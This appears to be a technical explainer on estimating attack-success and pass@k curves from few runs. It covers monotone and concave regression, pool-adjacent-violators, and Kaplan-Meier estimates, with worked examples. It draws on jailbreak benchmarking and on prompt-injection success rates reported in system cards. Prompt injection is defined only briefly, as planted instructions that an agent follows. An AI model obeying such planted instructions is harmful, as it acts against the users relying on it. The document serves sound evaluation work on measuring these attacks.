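# Monotone regression and spline fits for attack success against sampling budget when runs are few

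## What does an attack-success curve measure, and what do a few runs leave uncertain?

An attack-success curve plots how often attacks on an AI system succeed against how many tries the attacker gets. AI developers and government testers use such curves to judge safeguards. They also plot capabilities this way, counting solved problems instead of successful attacks. The data are often sparse because a single try at a hard task can use millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and the usual measure of how much work a model has done). With about five runs per task, the plotted points jump around, so an analyst who wants a usable curve has to add an assumption. The analyst can use monotone regression, which requires that the curve never fall as the number of tries grows, or fit a spline, a flexible curve, and assume that the true curve is smooth. Which assumption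 is more trustworthy depends on what the points measure and how noisy they are.

### Attempts, budgets and rates

An attempt is one try at a task or an attack. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The budget is the number of attempts or tokens the evaluator allows on one task. A run is one complete execution of the evaluation on one task at a given budget, so a run with a budget of eight attempts only records whether at least one of the eight succeeded. ASR@k, the attack success rate at k, is the expected share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts. Researchers who measure capabilities call the same quantity pass@k.

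Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual estimate for attacks that try to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In slightly simplified notation, for n tasks and a cap of K attempts on each:

estimated ASR = (number of tasks with a success at some attempt t ≤ Kᵢ) / n, with Kᵢ ≤ K

Here Kᵢ is the number of attempts the evaluator actually made on task i, which falls short of K if the evaluator stops at the first success. The result is a fraction of tasks and not of responses, and that makes it very sensitive to K. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, then

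P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this gives a success rate of 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, though each attempt is still only 1% likely to succeed. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post from a maker of testing software, applies the same arithmetic to 392 attempts and gets 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers counted the best of 392 tries per task for one method and a single try for the other.

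Rankings of attack methods can reverse for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on one model and 50 requests. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the second could use only one. When both were limited to five responses per request, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers note that they also cut the number of separate searches in the first method, so the cap alone may not explain the reversal. The choice of judge can matter even more. For example, one method scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

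Testing at a single budget is just as misleading for capabilities. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens instead of the typical published budget of 64,000, and scores kept rising well past 64,000. A low score at that budget may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so a comparison at one small budget can understate the progress between generations.

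### Three ways to collect the data

In nested data, success at every budget is computed from the same batch of attempts, for example 200 on each task. A task first broken at attempt 3 counts as a success at every budget of 3 or more, so the curve cannot fall, however noisy the data. The estimate also need not depend on the order of the attempts. If c of n attempts on a task succeeded, the share of k-attempt subsets with at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten attempts with two successes give 1 − 56/120, about 0.53, at k = 3. Because the budgets share attempts, their errors are correlated. One lucky success raises the estimate at many budgets at once, so the curve can look smooth while being wrong along most of its length.

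A second design follows each run until the first success or a cap. McFadyen and colleagues used it in the part of their experiment where the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. They made five such runs per task and recorded how many tokens each had used when it succeeded. The share of runs that had succeeded by each token count is a cumulative success curve, which again cannot fall. But when a run hits the cap, we learn only that success would have taken more than the cap, and when a run succeeds early, we don't see what later attempts would have done. The attempts are also not independent, because the model was told that its earlier answers failed.

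Separate-budget data come from independent runs at each budget: five runs with one attempt allowed, five new runs with two, and so on. This design takes more runs, but it is the natural choice when the budget itself may change behaviour, for instance because an agent plans differently when it knows it has a million tokens. Because the runs are independent, the observed success rate at four attempts can fall below the rate at two by chance. Requiring the curve to rise can therefore change the result in this design, but not in the other two, where the raw curve already rises.

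### Attack success in a current system card

Developers now publish some of these figures in system cards, the long test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example. Fable 5.1 has had a successor since November 9, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read and succeeds if the agent follows them. The security firm Gray Swan tested the models on 37 scenarios with a pool of 1,804 attacks.

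| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 15 if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The last column, which is not Anthropic's, applies 1 − (1 − p)^15 to the one-attempt rate and is too high each time. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, where a true 0.07% would appear as 0.1%, but not for the other two. Older figures show a much larger gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100, where identical independent attempts would have reached 99%. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, a level that identical independent attempts would have passed at the eighth. This is probably because some tasks are far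 harder than others, so an attacker soon succeeds on the easy ones and is left with the hard ones. Whatever the reason, nobody can safely work out the rest of the curve from the one-attempt rate.

The card also contains a plain case of nested data. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, and Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Without the optional extra safeguards, and with the models' step-by-step thinking switched on, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. That is a ratio of more than three to one. Counted by scenario, the two are much closer, at 31 of 40 and 27 of 40. (These are rates for a system more than for a model: safety filters passed 95% of the answered Fable 5.1 requests, and 57% of those for Opus 5, to the older Opus 4.8.)

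A smaller test in the same card had 14 computer-use scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. The attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the difference "not distinguishable from noise", and that seems right. Counting scenarios with at least one success reverses the order, because the two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios and all five against Opus 5 were in the same one.

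### What five runs can show

If 2,800 attempts can leave two models tied, five runs will leave a great deal open. Suppose the true ASR at some budget is p, and an evaluator makes r independent runs, each on a freshly drawn task. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the observed rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/r)

which is, roughly, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one over many repetitions of the evaluation. For five runs and p = 0.3 it comes to √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5) = √0.042, or about 0.20. So the estimate is 30%, give or take 20 points. Five runs cannot even produce the value 0.3, since the only possible rates are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. Halving the error takes 20 runs, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 84.

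In practice p is unknown, so analysts substitute the observed rate. The resulting standard error is badly wrong when that rate is near 0 or 1. Zero successes in five runs would give a standard error of zero, yet a true rate of 45% produces five straight failures about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The number of tasks matters too. Five runs on one task estimate the success rate for that task but give little information about other tasks. Five runs on each of 100 tasks give a much steadier average, but the choice of tasks then becomes another source of error. McFadyen and colleagues had 100 tasks on several benchmarks, 12 on FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) and one on The Last Ones, a long cybersecurity exercise.

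The six-budget example is an invented evaluation with separate-budget data. It has five runs at each of six budgets, and each run uses a freshly drawn task.

| Budget (attempts) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Raw rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The observed success rate drops twice, between budgets 2 and 4 and again between 8 and 16. This is weak evidence that extra attempts lower the true rate. If the true rate were 0.3 at two neighbouring budgets, the observed rate would be lower at the larger budget with probability 0.36. Even if the true rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the observed rate would still drop about one time in seven. With five pairs of neighbouring budgets, we should expect a drop or two.

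### Shapes, and four meanings of "robust"

A monotone curve never falls as the budget grows. The raw rates above are not monotone, and isotonic regression replaces them with the closest monotone sequence in squared distance. A concave curve's gain per extra unit of budget never increases, so a curve that is both monotone and concave rises and flattens. Equivalently, the failure curve (one minus success) is convex. Evaluators often plot budgets on a logarithmic scale, which can make a concave curve appear to accelerate. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time on each independent attempt reaches 9.6% at 10 attempts and 63% at 100. The curve steepens on a logarithmic axis, but the average gain per attempt falls from about 0.95 points between 1 and 10 attempts to 0.6 between 10 and 100.

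A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces, often cubics, that join at points called knots. The analyst usually chooses how many knots to use and where to put them. Between knots, the curve can bend only as much as a single polynomial can, so adding knots lets it follow the data more closely, including the noise.

People who call one of these methods "robust" may mean any of four things. Often they mean that sampling error is small, so the fitted curve would change little if the evaluator repeated everything with new runs. They may instead mean that one odd run has little influence. In the six-budget example, if one successful run at budget 32 had failed, the raw rate there would have been 0.6 instead of 0.8. Robustness in this second sense depends on how far the fitted curve would move in response, and at which budgets.

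Robustness can also mean that the curve depends little on the analyst's choices. Two people with the same 30 results should not publish different curves because one put a knot at 4 and the other at 8. Finally, it can mean that the fit does not mislead when the assumed shape is false. Suppose an agent gets worse after its tenth attempt, perhaps because a long record of failures confuses it. A monotone fit cannot show that decline, however many runs the evaluator collects.

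A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. An analyst who reported 50% at every budget regardless of the data would have no sampling error, and no unusual run could change the result. The raw rates, by contrast, assume no shape and leave the analyst nothing to choose, but with five runs they typically miss a true rate of 30% by about 20 points.

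## When must the curve rise and flatten?

Forcing a fitted curve to rise, or to rise and flatten, makes sense only if the true curve has that shape. A simple model of repeated attempts shows when it does. In this model, each task has its own fixed success probability p, and attempts are independent given p. The value of p depends on the set-up as well as the task. Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that changing the token cap or the scorer changes what the evaluator is measuring.

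### From one task to the whole curve

On a task with success probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The average of this over tasks is the failure curve, F(k), and the attack success rate is what remains:

F(k) = E[(1 − p)^k]

ASR@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

Here E stands for the average over the success distribution, which describes how p varies across tasks. The gain from the kth attempt is

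ASR@k − ASR@(k − 1) = E[p(1 − p)^(k−1)]

which is the chance that a randomly chosen task withstands k − 1 attempts and breaks at the next. A probability is never negative, so the curve never falls. The gain from the following attempt has one more factor of 1 − p inside the average, and since that factor is at most 1, the gains never grow. The curve is therefore monotone and concave whatever the success distribution.

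The same argument applies to higher-order differences. Taking differences of the failure curve m times, flipping the sign each time, gives E[p^m(1 − p)^k]. This is the chance that k attempts fail and the next m all succeed, so it is never negative either. The differences therefore alternate in sign from one order to the next, and mathematicians call such a sequence completely monotone. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that the converse also holds, so any completely monotone sequence that starts at 1 is the failure curve of exactly one success distribution.

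Concave regression uses only the first two of these conditions, so it can fit a curve that no success distribution can produce. For example, a curve with 20% success at one attempt, 40% at two and 60% at three rises, and its gains never grow. But equal gains from the first two attempts would require the average of p² to be zero. Then p would be zero on every task, which contradicts the 20% success rate at one attempt. Given that 20% rate, the highest rate possible under the model at two attempts is 36%, which occurs when every task has p = 0.2.

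Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general version. If s is the average success probability, ASR@k cannot exceed 1 − (1 − s)^k, and for k > 1 it equals that bound only if all tasks are equally hard. The bound holds because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal tasks is larger than its value at the average p. The calculation for identical attempts overshot Anthropic's published rates in every row, as expected if the scenarios differ in difficulty. Bay and Yearick assume only that the order of the attempts carries no information and that the evaluator could always add more, which is weaker than assuming full independence. By de Finetti's theorem, the results then behave as if someone had first drawn a hidden success rate and then made independent attempts at that rate.

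Two models with the same one-attempt success rate can have very different curves. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at one attempt, but at five the first reaches 97% and the second is still at 50%. The curve levels off at the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving, and a high ceiling may reflect little skill. On a set of maths questions with only 30 possible answers, a small language model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts at each, which Dragoi and colleagues attribute to guessing.

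*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and reports that the formula's curves closely match measured ones for language models working on invented algebra problems. This supports the formula but is unsurprising, since separate answers to the same prompt are independent by design. It is weaker evidence that the formula fits an attacker who learns from each failure.

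### Easy tasks leave first

The gain from an extra attempt shrinks even when all tasks are equally hard, because fewer unbroken tasks remain. When tasks differ, the chance of breaking each remaining task falls as well. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The first attempt breaks half of all tasks, and nine in ten of those left are hard ones. The second attempt therefore succeeds on only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the tasks that reach it, and the third on about 11%, although no individual task has become harder. The overall success rate goes from 50% to 59% to 63.5%, whereas tasks that all had p = 0.5 would give 50%, 75% and 87.5%.

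Huang also derives the size of each drop. If μᵣ is the average p among the tasks that reach attempt r, and Varᵣ(p) is the variance of p among them, then

μᵣ₊₁ = μᵣ − Varᵣ(p) / (1 − μᵣ)

In the example, this gives 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. The chance falls faster when the remaining tasks differ more, and it stops falling only when they are all alike.

Real data show the same pattern. For one version of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software tasks, Huang estimates success rates of 59.7%, 66.1%, 68.5% and 70.0% with one to four attempts. By these estimates, the second attempt solved about 16% of the tasks still unsolved, the third 7% and the fourth 5%. If every task had had the same 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would have solved about 97%.

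Such numbers can arise even if later attempts are no worse than earlier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, addresses a related problem with curves that plot an agent's success against task length. Some analysts had taken these curves to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail, minute by minute, as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that differences between tasks could produce the same curves even if the risk of failure within each task were constant or rising. Likewise, if the second attempt in Huang's example were slightly better on every task, at 0.95 and 0.12, the chance of success among the remaining tasks would still fall, from 50% to about 20%.

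The curve can flatten even if p is not constant. We can treat the number of attempts until the first success as a lifetime, like the component lifetimes that reliability engineers study. Langberg, León and colleagues, in *Extreme Points of the Class of Discrete Decreasing Failure Rate Life Distributions*, proved that a mixture of lifetimes with decreasing failure rates also has a decreasing failure rate. So if the chance of success never increases from one attempt to the next on any task, it never increases across the pool of tasks not yet broken, and the curve is concave. This applies to an attacker who tries the best ideas first. If an attacker instead needs two failures to learn something useful, the curve could be flat for two attempts and then jump.

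The curve must rise if a larger budget includes all the attempts of the smaller one and a scored success stays a success. The rise is not guaranteed if changing the budget also changes the attempts themselves. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, with the same total number of tokens. Using ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, however, three of the six models did worse with ten runs, presumably because each short run had a much smaller chance of success.

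### Attempts, log attempts and tokens

A rising curve still rises if we stretch or squeeze the budget axis, since larger budgets stay to the right of smaller ones. But rescaling the axis can remove concavity. The curve for the earlier attack with p = 0.01 lost its concavity on a logarithmic axis because each equal step to the right adds more attempts than the last.

In the language of calculus, the slope against log k is k times the slope against k. For a single small p, ASR@k is close to 1 − e^(−pk), and the slope on the logarithmic axis is pk·e^(−pk). It increases until k = 1/p and decreases afterwards. The curve is therefore S-shaped, and it stops steepening at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With p = 0.01 the numbers are:

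| Attempts | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 14.9% | 27.5% | 47.4% | 72.4% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| Points gained in the last doubling | 7.1 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Points gained per extra attempt | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

An analyst who required concavity in log attempts would rule out the left half of this curve, although the simplest possible attack produces it. The constraint has to apply to attempts, even if the chart has a logarithmic axis. Isotonic regression raises no such problem, because it uses only the order of the budgets. (When p varies over several orders of magnitude, many S-shapes overlap, and the average can look almost straight on a logarithmic axis.)

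If the budget is measured in tokens, the curve's shape also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses. If every attempt uses the same number, only the units change and the curve stays concave. It also stays concave if later attempts use more tokens, since the shrinking gains are then spread over more tokens. If later attempts use fewer, the curve may not be concave. In Huang's coding data, the curve is also concave in dollars, since the first attempt cost about $0.70 per solved task and each additional solved task cost $3.02 at the second attempt, $6.96 at the third and $10.14 at the fourth.

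In a single long run, the curve can start flat and then climb steeply, because an agent may need a million tokens to produce its first answer and cannot succeed before then. This doesn't contradict the attempt model, which doesn't cover progress inside an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues call the start of the climb the onset and define it as the first token budget at which success exceeds 5%. Newer models tended to reach it with fewer tokens. There is no general reason to expect concavity below the onset.

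### The direct estimator already has these shapes

Most evaluators who collect nested data estimate the curve with the formula from the previous section, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for a task with c successes in n attempts. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Any particular set of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the formula averages over all such sets, so it is right on average. Putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k looks simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives estimates that are consistently too low. With two successes in five attempts, the two methods give:

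| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimator | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − (1 − 0.4)^k | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

To see why the direct estimates always rise and flatten, imagine shuffling the n results. The estimate at k is the chance that the first success in the shuffled order comes at position k or earlier. The gain at k is the chance that it comes at exactly that position, which for c ≥ 1 is

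C(n − k, c − 1) / C(n, c)

because the other c − 1 successes must all lie in the last n − k positions. This is never negative, and it cannot grow with k, since fewer positions remain. For two successes in five the gains are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A task with no successes contributes a flat line at zero. Averaging over tasks preserves both properties. The higher-order differences also have the right signs as far as n attempts allow, because each is the chance that the shuffled order begins with k failures followed by m successes.

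Isotonic regression therefore changes nothing on nested data, and concave regression does not change the direct estimates either, so neither method can reduce their error, which may be large. A task with p = 0.1 produces exactly two successes in five samples about 7% of the time. The estimated curve then rises from 0.4 to 1, while the true curve rises from 0.1 to 0.41.

The smooth shape is no evidence for the attempt model either. Suppose an attacker fails three times, learns something and then succeeds twice. The direct estimator ignores the order of the attempts, so it estimates a 0.4 chance of success on one attempt, although a fresh first attempt would probably fail. An evaluator who suspects learning or fatigue should look at the results in their original order.

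Huang's curve for the coding agent comes from the same estimator, with four runs per task, so it had to be concave. But the estimator does not force the chance of success among the remaining tasks to fall. In the example with two successes in five runs, that chance rises from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.67, because each failure drawn increases the share of successes among the runs left. The fall in Huang's data is therefore evidence that the tasks differ.

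The direct estimator stops at k = n, and Singh and Singh prove that going further generally requires an assumption about the success distribution.

### A government study with five runs per task

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a different kind of nested curve. In their main experiment, they ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Some runs gave feedback and ended at the first correct answer, as described earlier. In the others, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and it carried on. Each model made five runs of each kind per task, capped at 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part so that it could continue. The researchers also reused data from two cybersecurity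 benchmarks, again with five runs per task.

For run i, let sᵢ be the best score the run ever reaches and κᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. The curve at budget t is

S(t) = average over runs of (sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, otherwise 0)

Each run can raise the curve by one step but can never lower it. A model still counts as successful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, though scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The curve doesn't have to be concave, because it keeps the successes where they occurred instead of averaging over reshuffled orders. Isotonic regression would leave the curve unchanged, but concave regression might change it.

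The flat end of such a curve partly reflects the stopping rule. A second language model ended a run when it judged three or more successive answers to be equivalent. More than nine in ten runs without feedback ended this way on four of the five benchmarks. A run stopped this way before succeeding counts as a failure at every larger budget, even though it might have succeeded with its remaining tokens.

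The gains from larger budgets varied widely. TerminalBench tests command-line work, SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, and HealthBench tests medical advice.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
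| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The final column, calculated from the others, shows that the mean gain per tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench is close to that on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's total gain looks small because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. Feedback also raised the mean gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

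To judge whether a curve was still growing at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They describe anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. By this measure all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and so were all ten on a set of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. On HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

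The threshold of one point per tenfold increase is very small for data of this size, amounting to only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs on each, a single success in that doubling gives g = 0.7 and two give 1.3, so the result of one run in 500 can determine whether a curve counts as still growing. On the 12 FrontierMath tasks, one such success gives g = 5.5.

A curve with a low g can also be far from its ceiling. If every attempt on every task had a one in 10,000 chance of success, going from 16 to 32 attempts would add only 0.16 percentage points. The resulting g of 0.5 indicates weak remaining growth, yet the curve would reach 63% at 10,000 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues saw both kinds of flatness on The Last Ones, where the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off before the cap. They think the oldest was limited by its abilities, whereas the newest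 had already completed most of the exercise.

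## How do isotonic and concave regression fit a curve?

In both methods, the fitted curve is the one closest to the observed rates among all curves of the required shape. The analyst does not choose knots or an amount of smoothing. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, describe the fit geometrically. In the six-budget example, the six raw rates are one point in six-dimensional space, the curves of the required shape form a convex cone in that space, and the fit is the point of the cone nearest to the data. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point, so two analysts who use the same data, weights and shape will get the same fitted rates.

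### Pooling neighbours that are out of order

Let yᵢ be the raw success rate at the ith budget, wᵢ the number of runs behind it and θᵢ the fitted rate. Isotonic regression chooses the θs that minimise

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − θᵢ)², subject to θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₘ

The usual way to solve this is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Start at the smallest budget and move up. When a rate is lower than the one before it, replace both with their weighted average. If the average is now lower than the rate to its left, pool that one too, and carry on until the whole sequence is in order. On the six-budget example this takes two steps:

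| Budget (attempts) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After pooling 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After pooling 8 and 16 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Budgets 2 and 4 together had one success in ten runs, and budgets 8 and 16 together had three in ten. If all five runs at budget 8 had failed, its rate of 0 would have been below the pooled rate of 0.1 for budgets 2 and 4, and the algorithm would have merged budgets 2, 4 and 8 into a block with one success in 15 runs. The weights matter when budgets have different numbers of runs. With 20 failed runs at budget 4 instead of five, the first block would have had one success in 25 runs, or a rate of 0.04.

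Two neighbouring budgets whose raw rates are out of order must get the same fitted value. Suppose a fit strictly rises from budget 8 to budget 16, where the raw rates are 0.4 and 0.2. Then its value at 8 is below 0.4, or its value at 16 is above 0.2, or both. Moving such a value slightly towards its raw rate improves the fit without breaking the order, so the best fit cannot rise between these two budgets. The two budgets then act as a single observation with ten runs, and the same argument applies to that block and its neighbours.

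There is also an explicit formula. If Av(u, v) is the weighted average of the raw rates from the uth budget to the vth, then

θⱼ = min over v ≥ j of [ max over u ≤ j of Av(u, v) ]

For budget 4, the third in the list, the highest average among stretches that end there is 0.1, from the stretch that starts at budget 2. For stretches that end at 8, 16 and 32, the highest averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.35. The fitted value at budget 4 is the smallest of these four averages, 0.1.

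Groeneboom (2025) gives a graphical version in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring*. One plots the running total of successes against the running total of runs, then pulls a string tight underneath the points. In the example, the points are (0, 0), (5, 0), (10, 1), (15, 1), (20, 3), (25, 4) and (30, 8). The string touches all of them except those at 10 and 20 runs, and the slopes of its straight stretches, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, are the fitted rates.

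Kotłowski, Koolen and Malek (2016) point out in *Online Isotonic Regression* that only the order of the budgets matters, so the fit constrains the curve very little between them. At 24 attempts, a nondecreasing curve through the fitted values could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

### The same answer from the binomial likelihood

Squared distance may look like an odd criterion for counts of successes. The more natural one is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts if the fitted rates were true. For sᵢ successes in nᵢ independent runs, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

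Σ [sᵢ log θᵢ + (nᵢ − sᵢ) log(1 − θᵢ)]

Each term is highest when θᵢ equals the raw rate and decreases on both sides, and the best common value for a block is its pooled share of successes. The argument for pooling used only the corresponding properties of squared distance, so it also applies to the likelihood, and the two criteria give the same fit.

The likelihood also measures how much the order constraint worsens the fit. In the six-budget example, the observed counts are about 2.7 times as probable under the raw rates as under the isotonic fit. This is a small difference, given that the raw rates match every count as closely as possible.

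Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same comparison to look for faulty test questions. They ranked six language models by overall score on a benchmark, collected 20 answers from each model to each question, and fitted an isotonic curve to the share of correct answers against model rank instead of budget. They measured disorder as twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (1.98 in the six-budget example) and flagged a question if simulations suggested that chance would rarely produce so large a value. They flagged 48% to 58% of questions in GPQA (graduate-level science), depending on which six models they used, and 4% to 8% in MATH (competition problems). Some of the flagged questions they inspected had wrong reference answers or duplicate options.

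Hu and colleagues kept the raw rates alongside the fitted ones because pooling can turn a sequence with large reversals into a flat line. For an attack curve, a reader who sees only fitted rates of 0.3 at budgets 8 and 16 cannot tell whether the raw rates were both 0.3 or were 0.6 and 0.

### Average over tasks before fitting

An evaluator with many tasks could fit a curve to each task and then average the curves, or average the rates first and fit one curve. These two methods can give different results. Suppose task A has rates of 0.4 and 0.2 at two budgets, and task B has 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.3 at both budgets, so the fit to the averages is flat. Fitting each task separately changes task A's rates to 0.3 and 0.3 and leaves task B's unchanged, so the average of the two fits rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

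That rise comes entirely from the method. Pooling removes every chance fall and keeps every chance rise, so averaging the fits over more tasks doesn't remove the bias. With five runs per task at each of two budgets and a true rate of 30% at both, the expected gain in the averaged fits is about 11 percentage points. The evaluator should average the success rates across tasks before fitting the curve.

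### From fuzes to attack runs

Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, introduced the pooling method and proved that it maximises the binomial likelihood. They remarked that such grouping "might very well appeal to an investigator on purely intuitive grounds". They had in mind data from bio-assay, in which experimenters give groups of animals different doses and count how many respond. They were also considering a problem Milton Friedman had written about, involving proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target.

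A 1959 draft of the National Bureau of Standards' *Manual on Experimental Statistics for Ordnance Engineers* shows what fuze data looked like. In its example, engineers applied 11 voltages, from 10 to 60, to groups of 10 to 13 fuzes and counted how many fired in time. The share rose from 0 to 100%. Each fuze has a critical level at which it would respond, but nobody can observe it. A test reveals only whether the level applied was high enough, and it destroys or alters the fuze, so the engineer cannot try again at a higher one. (The observed shares never fell, so pooling would have left them alone. The manual itself recommends other methods.)

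Separate-budget data have the same structure. Each run has a hidden number, the attempt at which it would first succeed if it continued indefinitely. A run with a budget of eight shows only whether that number is at most eight. Statisticians call these current status data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Ordered Multinomial Parameters* (Jewell and Kalbfleisch, 2003) gives an example using data on 3,581 women from a US health survey of the early 1960s. Researchers did not trust the women's memory of their age at menopause, so later analysts used only each woman's current age and whether menopause had happened. Isotonic regression can estimate the distribution of ages at menopause from these data alone.

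Jewell and Kalbfleisch studied a harder case, in which the event can happen in more than one way. For example, a run may end in one of two kinds of success, and an evaluator may want a curve for each. Two separate isotonic fits can add up to more than 100% at some budgets. Jewell and Kalbfleisch's algorithm avoids this by fitting the curves together.

Isotonic regression also no longer matches maximum likelihood if the evaluator checks each run at more than one point. For example, the evaluator might check every run at two token counts, which vary from run to run, and record whether success came before the first, between the two or after the second. Groeneboom shows that the likelihood then contains differences between fitted values, so simple pooling no longer maximises it. Both the least-squares and the likelihood fit need repeated approximation. In simulations with 1,000 observations,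 the least-squares fit had slightly less variance overall, but the variance of the likelihood fit shrank faster as the sample grew to 10,000.

### When the logs show the moment of success

Many evaluators know more than whether a run succeeded, because the log shows when. The right tool for such data dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, studied items that researchers follow until an event happens or observation ends. For attack runs, the event is the first success, and observation ends at the cap. Let rⱼ be the number of runs still going just before attempt j, and dⱼ the number that succeed at it. The estimate is

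ASR@k = 1 − (1 − d₁/r₁)(1 − d₂/r₂) … (1 − dₖ/rₖ)

A run with a cap of four counts fully for the first four attempts and then drops out of the calculation.

To see the difference from isotonic regression, suppose we had logs for the six-budget example, and the success at budget 2 came on attempt 2, the two at budget 8 came on attempts 3 and 7, the one at budget 16 came on attempt 5, and the four at budget 32 came on attempts 2, 9, 14 and 30.

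| Attempt | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs still going | 25 | 19 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Successes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated ASR | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

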